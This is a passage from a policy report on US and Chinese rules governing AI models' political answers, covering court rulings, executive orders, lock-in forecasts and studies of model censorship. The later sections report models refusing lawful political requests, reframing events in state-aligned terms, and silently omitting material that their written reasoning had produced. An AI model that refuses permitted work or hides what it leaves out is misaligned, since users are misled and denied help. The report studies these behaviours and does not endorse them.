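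The third objection is that the rule may affect people who never deal with the government, by changing the models that companies sell to everyone. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will that the final clause still leaves officials some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". He also thought the final clause had less potential for political misuse than the earlier drafts and would do significantly less harm.

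Companies sometimes sell the government a separate model. Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. But in the same year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Whether the purchasing rule affects the models the public uses therefore depends on how an agency buys. It is least likely to do so where the customer is large enough to justify a separate model. It is also unlikely to do so where the vendor can satisfy the agency with a system prompt, which changes only that agency's product.

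### What the First Amendment allows

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech, but it does not oblige the government to buy a product it doesn't want. Legal difficulties arise when officials use a purchase to influence what a company says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could set conditions on how groups spent federal HIV/AIDS funding, but could not require them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as their own.

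By the same reasoning, an agency can probably require neutral answers from the chatbot it pays for. It would be much harder to defend requiring the vendor to change the version it sells to the public as well. The order as written stays within that limit because it covers only the models that agencies buy. A company would have a better case if it could show that officials had used the rule to punish it, for instance by cancelling a contract after the company's chief executive criticised the president.

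No court has yet ruled on the Unbiased AI Principles. The closest case is the government's dispute with Anthropic, which began over limits on how Claude could be used, not over its politics. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

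On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He warned that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a post and ordered every agency to stop using its products. He was using the language of the ideology rule in a dispute about weapons and surveillance, which is one reason people confuse the rule with the dispute.

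### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's only rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that they could not trust a company that criticised the department in the press. The court also noted that the department kept negotiating for a contract after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The judge accepted that the department may choose its AI vendor, but barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

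In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way on a parallel exclusion under a different law. The decision, issued on 25 September, was two to one. The majority found ample support for the view that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it concluded that the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on the company's support for AI regulation.

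The difference in laws explains part of the conflict. A 2018 law on supply-chain security lets an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. Only the appeals court in Washington may review such a decision. The California case also covered the president's order to every agency and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

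But the courts also disagreed about motive, and some evidence supports each view. The deadline was for accepting a contract term, so Anthropic's refusal is the obvious reason the department stopped buying Claude. The refusal is a poor explanation for telling a defence contractor not to use Claude in its unrelated civilian business. That restriction did little to secure the department's own systems and a lot to hurt Anthropic, so it is the measure for which the finding of punishment is most convincing.

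On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

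If the September ruling stands, it will help the government defend the ideology rule. A neutrality clause is also a contract term, and an agency could say that it dropped a vendor for refusing the term, not for its opinions. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic refused to permit certain uses of its product, while a company that rejected a neutrality clause would be refusing to change the content of its model's answers, which is closer to speech.

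### How far the American and Chinese rules reach

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies | Vendors that sell models to federal agencies and, under some clauses, their subcontractors |
| Main exemptions | Research and internal use | National security systems, free open-source models, contractors' incidental use |
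| Standard for answers | At least 90 percent of a sample free of 31 listed risks | No numerical threshold |
| Cost of refusing | Loss of the Chinese public market, and possible penalties | Loss of federal business |

China's rule applies far more widely, because it determines what companies may legally offer an entire population. Americans can still buy a left-wing or right-wing chatbot, and a company can sell one without telling any official. But within government purchasing, the American rule gives officials more discretion over what counts as a failure, because they have no pass marks to apply.

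The rules could conflict for a company that wants to sell in both China and the United States. A developer that trains a model to avoid content "undermining national unity", as the Chinese standard defines it, has intentionally encoded a political judgment. Under Vought's enhanced disclosure, an American agency could ask about that training and reject the model because of it. The company would probably need a separate version for each government. It could make the American version by removing a Chinese system prompt or filter, but if the model had learned the judgment in training, the company would have to retrain it.

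## What follows from US directives that change with each president?

The American purchasing rule rests on an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on these orders, and any later president can revoke one. Since 2020, Presidents Trump and Biden have used them to give agencies sharply different instructions about AI systems that produce unequal outcomes for different groups. If developers soon build an AI system that can make its values last, they may do so under whichever instruction happens to be in force.

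### Instructions on unequal outcomes, 2020 to 2026

Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* (2020) near the end of his first term. It set nine principles for AI that agencies build, buy or use. Among other things, the AI had to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and respectful of "our Nation's values". Agencies had to fix or retire any system inconsistent with the order. The order required agencies to respect civil rights, but it did not require them to compare a system's results by race or sex.

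Biden made equality between groups an explicit aim. The White House's *Executive Order 14091* (2023), signed in February, told agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity". In October, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) called for minimum practices that included "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts". A system has a disparate impact if it applies the same criteria to everyone but leaves one group worse off. The order also encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their underwriting models for such disparities.

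Two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned these aims into procedures. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covered AI that affects people's rights. Agencies had to test whether such a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and whether it could use other information, such as a postcode, as a stand-in for a protected trait, such as race. They had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity. If an agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

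OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) extended this to vendors, who had to identify potential biases and, where appropriate, hand over the results of discrimination tests. Vendors of general-purpose chatbots also had to use best practices to prevent "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content". That was the closest Biden's memos came to regulating a chatbot's opinions. "Otherwise harmful" is about as vague as "unsolicited ideological content" in GSA's 2026 clause, so officials under both presidents had some room to apply their own politics.

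On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked both of Biden's orders, along with 76 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", without defining either phrase, and gave OMB 60 days to revise both memos. OMB issued new ones on 3 April.

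The purchasing rule, the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), followed in July. It objects to incorporating DEI concepts into AI, and lists systemic racism among them. Biden's order of February 2023, 29 months earlier, had described "addressing systemic racism" in federal policies and programs as part of the government's task.

On 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued his guidance on the purchasing rule, Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws. The order instead sets up a task force to challenge them in court, has officials identify those that mandate ideological bias or alter truthful outputs, and restricts some federal funding to states that don't comply with a proposed national framework, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial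 Intelligence*, 2025). Officials might well identify a state law that made lenders adjust an accurate model because it approved fewer applicants from one group. Two years earlier, the federal government was encouraging its own regulators to look for that kind of disparity.

Another order, issued in June 2026, dealt with advanced AI and security. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticises it for leaving out lending, hiring and health care, where researchers have documented disparate impacts. Civil-rights laws still apply in those fields because an executive order cannot repeal them.

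### Where the instructions conflict

The instructions conflict less often than their wording suggests. Suppose an agency uses AI to choose which benefit applications to check for fraud, and it receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Group A has 100 applications with false claims, and Group B has 200. In both groups, the system flags 80 percent of the false applications and 5 percent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 125 applications from Group A (80 + 45) and 200 from Group B (160 + 40).

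Members of Group B face checks 60 percent more often, although the system makes each kind of error at the same rate for both groups. Under M-24-10, officials could have decided that this decreased equity and adjusted the system to flag fewer people in Group B. If the system ran on a language model, officials under Trump could say the same adjustment sacrifices accuracy to an ideological agenda. M-24-10 didn't settle such cases. It gave accuracy, precision and reliability as examples of performance, and these measures can lead to different conclusions. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and here it is 64 percent for Group A and 80 percent for Group B, so by that measure Group A is treated worse.

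Suppose instead that the system wrongly flags 12 percent of honest applicants in Group B, or 96 people instead of 40. M-24-10 would have required the agency to address the disparity. The 2020 order requires accuracy and respect for civil rights, and Order 14319 counts discrimination by race or sex as a fault. All the directives therefore give an agency a reason to fix a system that makes more mistakes about one group. They differ on what to do when accurate predictions lead to unequal results.

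### What stayed the same

The 2020 order has survived both changes of president. Biden's White House gave agencies' chief AI officers the responsibilities the order had created, and Trump's White House described the purchasing rule as building on it. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still lists the order. Congress has also told OMB to consider the order's principles when writing AI guidance, according to the statutory text in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. The order probably lasted partly because it is vague enough for a president of either party to define "our Nation's values" without amending it.

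Much of the contract process also survived. OMB already wanted vendors of general-purpose AI to document how they trained and tested their models and to report serious incidents within 72 hours where practicable. Vought's guidance calls for similar documents, and GSA's clause gives vendors 72 hours to report a material violation. The next president will therefore inherit a working system for inspecting models and could keep it while changing what inspectors look for.

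Both presidents also exempted national security systems, so a military superintelligence might fall outside all of these directives.

### Which rule will be in force at the decisive time?

A bad rule that lasts one presidential term does limited harm if the next government can undo it. But if a developer sets the values of an AI system during that term, and the system is powerful enough to make those values permanent, a rule meant to last four years could have permanent effects.

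Unless OMB's director provides otherwise, Vought's memo, M-26-04, expires on 11 December 2027, about 13 months before the next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. If the memo lapses, agencies would lose its detailed instructions, but the rule would remain because Order 14319 has no expiry date and GSA's clause is a separate document.

A rule can also be in force long before it has much effect. Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, but agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the minimum practices in M-24-10, and Trump revoked the order 50 days after that deadline. About 15 months passed between Order 14319 and the addition of a clause implementing it to GSA's standard contracts. If the next president revokes the order on taking office, the clause will have applied for about 27 months.

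Forecasts of AI progress suggest what might arrive before these dates, but they predict different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI", a term Legg has used for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, uses a stricter standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI with the best human experts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave separate estimates for an intelligence explosion and for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published.

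| Forecaster | What arrives | When | US political calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 | Around or before the expiry of M-26-04 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 | Either side of the change of term |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years of November 2026 | Near the end of this term |
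| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | This term or early in the next |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | 20% chance before 2029 | This term |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 | After at least three more presidential elections |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, since AI could match a typical person in 2027 and still take until 2040 to automate everything. None of these forecasts is for the decisive time. An AI that thinks about as well as an ordinary person might not let its owner overpower a rival state, so Minimal AGI is probably too early a marker. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an AGI that matches humans at every task, and Patel's forecast for every field comes closest to that. Even with such a system, the owner would need time to use it to gain lasting control.

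The chance that a rule is in force at the decisive time, T, is a sum over periods:

P(rule in force at T) = Σ P(T falls in the period) × P(rule in force, given that T falls in the period)

The rule in this example is Order 14319. All the numbers below are invented and based on the simplifying assumptions that the decisive time will come and that the order is certain to last until December 2027.

| Period | Chance the rule holds | Fast progress: chance of T | Product | Slow progress: chance of T | Product |
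|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 11 December 2027 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Then to 20 January 2029 | 80% | 40% | 32% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Then to 20 January 2033 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Later | 30% | 10% | 3% | 60% | 18% |
| **Total** | | | **65%** | | **41.4%** |

If progress is fast, 42 of the 65 percentage points come from the present term, so what this government does about its own rule matters a great deal. If progress is slow, only 8.4 of the 41.4 points come from this term, and the rest depends on whether later presidents keep the rule or bring it back.

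The chance that the rule holds may depend on when the decisive time comes. A government that saw such a system coming might renew a rule it would otherwise have dropped, or suspend one that slowed its developers. A rule in force may also not cover the system that matters, for instance because that system is military. If the chance that the rule covered it were only one in ten, the fast total would fall from 65 percent to 6.5 percent.

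### Correction, lottery or entrenchment

When parties alternate in power, it is often a good way to correct mistakes, because a new government has less reason to defend a failing policy and voters can compare two approaches. But the January 2025 reversal is a poor example. It came only 50 days after the deadline for M-24-10's practices, too soon for anyone to have learned much about how well they worked. The order that revoked Biden's AI order also called for a review of what agencies had done under it, so the revocation came before the review's findings. GSA's clause is a better example, since the agency softened its wording after companies and civil-liberties groups objected, without a change of president.

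Correction also requires another chance to decide. If the decisive time comes in 2028, voters in 2032 cannot repair the result, which may depend largely on which party happened to be in office. Suppose that permanently adopting the better party's rule is worth 100, the worse party's rule is worth 0, and a compromise that leaves the disputed questions open is worth 80. A coin toss between the parties is worth 50 on average, and so is permanent rule by one party if whoever chooses it can't tell which party is better. On these numbers, alternation is no worse than a blind permanent choice, but it is much worse than the compromise. Some of that compromise already exists in the principles that both presidents kept.

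The lottery comparison is also imperfect because people influence the outcome. Voters choose presidents, and governments can speed up or slow down AI development, so an administration has some control over whether the decisive time falls in its term.

That control becomes dangerous if a government expects its successor to reverse its rule, because the government then has a reason to make the rule harder to reverse. A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. If Congress enacted the national framework proposed in the December 2025 order, the framework would override conflicting state laws and remain in force after the president who proposed it left office. Biden's White House also told officials to promote common AI standards abroad, and a successor could not withdraw an international standard alone.

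Neither case is strong evidence of attempted entrenchment. Companies generally prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, and common standards make trade easier. Vought also set M-26-04 to expire 13 months before the end of the president's term, which would be a strange choice for a government trying to bind its successor.

The temptation would be much greater if very powerful AI were close. If the president's party loses the November 2028 election, it will have about ten weeks before it hands over power, and Hassabis's forecast window includes those weeks. An outgoing government can ordinarily do little in that time that its successor can't undo, but it might be able to make lasting changes if a decisive system were nearly finished. This worries me more than the lottery does, because each party's fear of the other's rule would give it a reason to make its own permanent.

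### Companies write most of the values

One reply is that presidents have less influence than this implies, because AI companies write most of a model's values themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at length how the companies want their models to behave. The two Unbiased AI Principles take up about 80 words, and the White House told OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and give vendors latitude in how they comply. Companies also replace their models often, so a model shaped by a revoked rule should soon go out of use. A company that releases a new model every four months will release twelve in a presidential term.

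Frequent retraining means that old rules leave fewer traces, which is a good reason not to treat each order as a turning point in models' political values. But it also lets a company adapt quickly to the current rule, which is less reassuring because the training of the decisive system matters most. Companies that expect the government to change hands might choose values that both parties can accept, which would be a useful effect of alternation, or they might follow whoever is in power.

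If companies write most of an AI's values, the values that last could be those of a few unelected executives and researchers. A president who disliked those values could not revoke them by executive order.

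## Do state requirements change how models behave?

If companies set most of a model's values, a state requirement matters only to the extent that it changes what they build. Chinese models refuse or alter political answers in ways that closely follow China's rules, and the rules probably explain a good part of this behavior. No comparable effect of the American purchasing rule is known.

### One request, three settings

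In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and other countries 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. These gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general weakness at answering questions does not fully explain them.

A model that refuses many political questions may just be cautious about everything. To test for this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Half the requests asked for help organising other people, and half only for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the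 government and half opposed it.

| Share of English requests refused | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

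The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked to do the same for Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. They refused 24 percent of requests to express support for the government, but 54 percent of requests to organise people in its support. Human censors in China have similar priorities. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors left a lot of criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to act together. Article 17 of China's Interim Measures reflects the same concern with mobilisation.

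However, the models are worse than the censors at separating criticism from attempts to organise people. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled 95 percent of the criticism as non-mobilising, so the refusals were not due to an inability to tell the difference. The fourth, Doubao, refused part of the task. A plausible explanation is that a company has more to fear from one forbidden answer than from many unnecessary refusals, even though the national standard also limits unnecessary refusals.

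Comparing groups of models gives much weaker evidence than changing the country within a request, which compares each model with itself. To check whether the Chinese models' extra refusals were specific to politics, the researchers also tested harmful requests of similar severity on other subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for politics. But of all the ways to split the eight models into two groups of four, nearly a quarter gave a result at least as large. The difference also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

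### Answers that hide what they leave out

When the requests were in Chinese, the models refused outright less often than in English, but they avoided helping without saying so in 23 percent of their answers, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would have missed these answers.

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a related behaviour in nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 answers about politically sensitive subjects and harmless comparison images, and two leading AI models judged each one. An answer counted as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's account. One such answer described the 1989 column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade.

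The most striking result concerns four successive versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Version | Refused | State-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Unlike a refusal, an answer that calls a detention camp a vocational training centre gives the user no sign that they should look elsewhere.

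Four versions are too few to establish a trend, since four numbers in random order will steadily rise or steadily fall one time in twelve. The versions also differ in size and design. The typical answer grew from 203 characters to 806, which leaves more room for an official phrase. Newer models may also recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, which they must do before they can reframe them. Alibaba may have changed how it trains its models on politics, but the figures could also have arisen without such a change.

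The percentages are probably too low, because the main AI judge flagged fewer than half of the answers that most of the human experts called state-aligned. But the experts often disagreed with one another.

Researchers can also find omissions by comparing a model's answer with its reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 writes out first. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. It returned an error or a blank on 12 of them. On another 72, the reasoning mentioned keywords from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither happened with 20 harmless topics. Some of the 72 answers had nothing to do with the question, so the model had produced relevant material and then left it out. Others may have discussed the topic in different words, which a keyword count would miss.

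### Taiwan and other claims China disputes

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked 19 models to write social media posts in English. The posts covered 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. Each claim came with four different prompts.

DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests and 18 percent of the critical ones. For Kimi K3, the rates were 88 and 24 percent. But for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, they were 99 and 92 percent, a smaller drop than for any OpenAI model in the test. So Chinese origin alone doesn't reliably predict what a particular model will write.

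Taiwan is a harder subject to score, because the Chinese and Taiwanese governments disagree about the basic facts. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English. None of the six Chinese models passed more than six questions in either language, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none. But Ko, who scored the answers, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so a carefully neutral answer could fail. France's Mistral Large 3 passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English, so Chinese law isn't the only possible cause of a low score.

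Ko says that 15 of the 17 models were biased by language, but the paper's results show different scores in the two languages for only 12. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant. It passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, and Ko suggests that its developer may have tuned it to spread propaganda abroad. Four questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. If language made no difference, four disagreements would all favor the same language one time in eight, just as four coin tosses would all match. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese text.

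### American models before and after the order

The American order calls for neutrality, and test results depend heavily on how researchers measure it. For The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked leading models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as "truth-seeking" and anti-woke, gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones.

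Much of this lean came from the test's instructions. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removed those instructions in stages, then dropped questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
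|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Even then, AI judges found at least a slight preference for the left in 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29 percent of Claude's, although most of these answers also treated right-leaning arguments fairly. An agency that tested GPT-5.5 for neutrality could therefore get very different results just by changing the length of the answers it asked for.

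Developers' own tests produce milder results. Anthropic tested even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models, so it is less likely that the company designed the test to favour them. A model can score highly and still have a political lean. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax but favour the tax when a user asks for a 30-word answer.

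OpenAI has its own test of about 500 prompts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises both companies for revealing too little about how they developed their tests and whether outsiders have audited them.

Brookings also came closest to comparing models before and after Order 14319. For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chat models and found most of them left of centre. In late 2025, Brookings tested seven chatbots with Rozado's wording and compared the answers with his results. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved to the right, and a second quiz still placed it on the left.

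These results are weak evidence about whether the order changed how models behave. Musk had publicly promised to fix a Grok answer he disliked, and a new version gave a different answer the next day, so his views explain Grok's shift at least as well as the order does. The lack of change in the other models is unsurprising because GSA's contract clause did not become mandatory until about a year after the tests, and Brookings tested public versions, which the order doesn't cover.

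No known study isolates the order's effect. Researchers could test for it by asking models the same questions before and after October 2026, when the clause took effect. They could then compare models from companies that sell to federal agencies with models from companies that don't, and government versions of a model with public ones.

### Which differences come from the law?

The text a model learned from, the language of the question, the company's choices and the law all affect the model's answers. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West. They also differed by language, between American companies, and between Chinese models aimed at customers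 at home and those aimed at customers abroad. The law of the developer's country cannot by itself explain differences between companies in the same country.

On ordinary political questions, models from different countries can be alike. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Ko, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found that most leaned left or centre-left. In the Post's test, DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which China still uses.

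Each way of comparing models removes some explanations and leaves others:

| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and foreign models, same questions | Differences between the questions | Law, training data and company choices |
| One model, same request about different countries | General caution | Why the model treats China differently |
| One model, same question in different languages | Differences between models | Whether the cause is the text in each language or later training |
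| Chinese companies with each other | National law as the whole explanation | Data, company choices and uneven enforcement |
| The same model, downloaded and hosted | Differences in training | Whether a filter or a system prompt causes the gap |

American models are a useful baseline for Liu and colleagues' experiment because Chinese law didn't shape their training. They too refused more requests about China, by 22.9 percentage points, perhaps because their developers worried about helping users do something that could get the users arrested. The gap for the Chinese models was 62.1 points (86.1 − 24.0), which leaves 39.2 points attributable to something specific to China. This estimate is rough because it assumes that ordinary caution and foreign text would have affected both groups equally. The remainder combines the effects of Chinese law, training data and company policy.

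Models can use state-aligned wording even when no law requires it. In Yang and colleagues' test, the two non-Chinese models gave state-aligned answers to 1.6 percent of English prompts and 6.4 percent of Chinese ones. Waight and colleagues likewise found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, they also found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, but state media in the training data is a likely cause.

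Training data explains refusals less well than it explains reframing. A model trained mostly on state media may learn to repeat the official account of a protest, but it is unlikely to learn from news articles to decline to help with a petition. Developers usually teach refusal in post-training, so a refusal is better evidence of a deliberate choice. Chinese companies have an obvious reason to make that choice, because they must show that their models refuse certain questions before they can launch them. The law is therefore probably a cause of much of the refusal, but its role in the reframing is less certain. Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove that regulation is the cause, and Liu and colleagues say the same of theirs.

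The effect of the Interim Measures of 2023 is hard to measure by comparing Chinese chatbots from before and after, because few existed earlier and the companies behind them already had to follow older internet censorship rules. Comparing companies is more informative. Z.ai is subject to the same national law as DeepSeek, yet its model GLM 5.2 readily wrote posts critical of China, so the company had some choice in how its model behaved. Z.ai may apply a looser policy abroad, where the Measures appear not to apply, or it may have trained the model differently.

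### In the weights or in the service?

Many Chinese services combine restrictions trained into the model with a separate output filter, and only the trained restrictions remain when someone downloads the model. Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China with an error message. Kimi complied with about 48 of the 200, or 24 percent, compared with 88 percent for harmless claims. If it had complied with all 55 blocked requests as well, its rate would have been 52 percent, so the visible filter can explain at most 28 points of the 64-point gap. The rest must come from the model itself, its system prompt or a filter that doesn't show an error message.

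The Chinese models refused more than a quarter of requests about invented places, such as a petition in a made-up town, while the American models refused almost none. This also suggests that filters do not explain all the refusals, since a filter that looks for sensitive Chinese names would not catch these requests.

Tests of models with published weights give more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, so a company's online filter can't explain the state-aligned answers. They also cite *R1dacted* (2025), in which Naseh and colleagues traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the weights as well as the hosted service. The two open-weight models in Liu and colleagues' experiment add little evidence, because the published average combines an American model with a Chinese one.

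Developers often train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, a method known as distillation. Companies in many countries now build on Chinese open-weight models, so if distillation passes on political restrictions, those restrictions could spread to products whose developers never dealt with a Chinese regulator. Ko reports that Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. Qiu and colleagues note that these distilled models censored far more topics than the full R1 did in their own audit.

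But the distilled models in that comparison were versions of Qwen, which is made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. Alibaba's training may have taught them to refuse before they were trained on any of DeepSeek's outputs. If an American model picked up the same refusals after training on R1's answers, that would be much better evidence of inheritance.

Later training can also weaken the effects of earlier training. Rozado moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum with only modest amounts of data. Ko reports that Perplexity, an American search company, has offered a less censored version of DeepSeek. A restriction trained into a model's weights can therefore outlast the rule that caused it only if later developers leave it in place, either because they don't notice it or because they don't care.

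### Refusing a topic and holding a value

A model refuses a topic if it withholds help when that topic comes up. It holds a value, in the sense that matters for a future AI, if it consistently favours some outcomes over others, including in situations its developers never trained it on. A superintelligence that only declined to discuss Tiananmen Square would be very different from one that preferred one-party rule.

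Most of the Chinese evidence looks more like refusal than a change in the models' values. A model whose values opposed petitions would not write a detailed plan for one in Canada. A model with pro-government values might help organise the Chinese government's supporters, but the Chinese models refused more than half of such requests. The Party distrusts gatherings it didn't organise, so these refusals could also come from a model that has absorbed the Party's preferences. But a simpler explanation is that companies trained the models to avoid anything that might cause trouble with the regulator.

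Some answers do express a value. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when DeepSeek was asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, it supported suppressing the parents who protested and justified restrictions on news coverage. Both judgments put public order above the right to complain. But this is a single case about a real Chinese event, so the model may have been repeating an official position. A better test would describe a similar poisoning in an invented country and compare the advice of Chinese and American models.

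DeepSeek R1's reasoning about Taiwan is ambiguous in the same way. In Ko's test, the reasoning stated as fact that Taiwan has always been part of China, but it also included a reminder that the model "must accurately convey" the One China principle. The reminder reads more like following an instruction than expressing a belief, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its answers.

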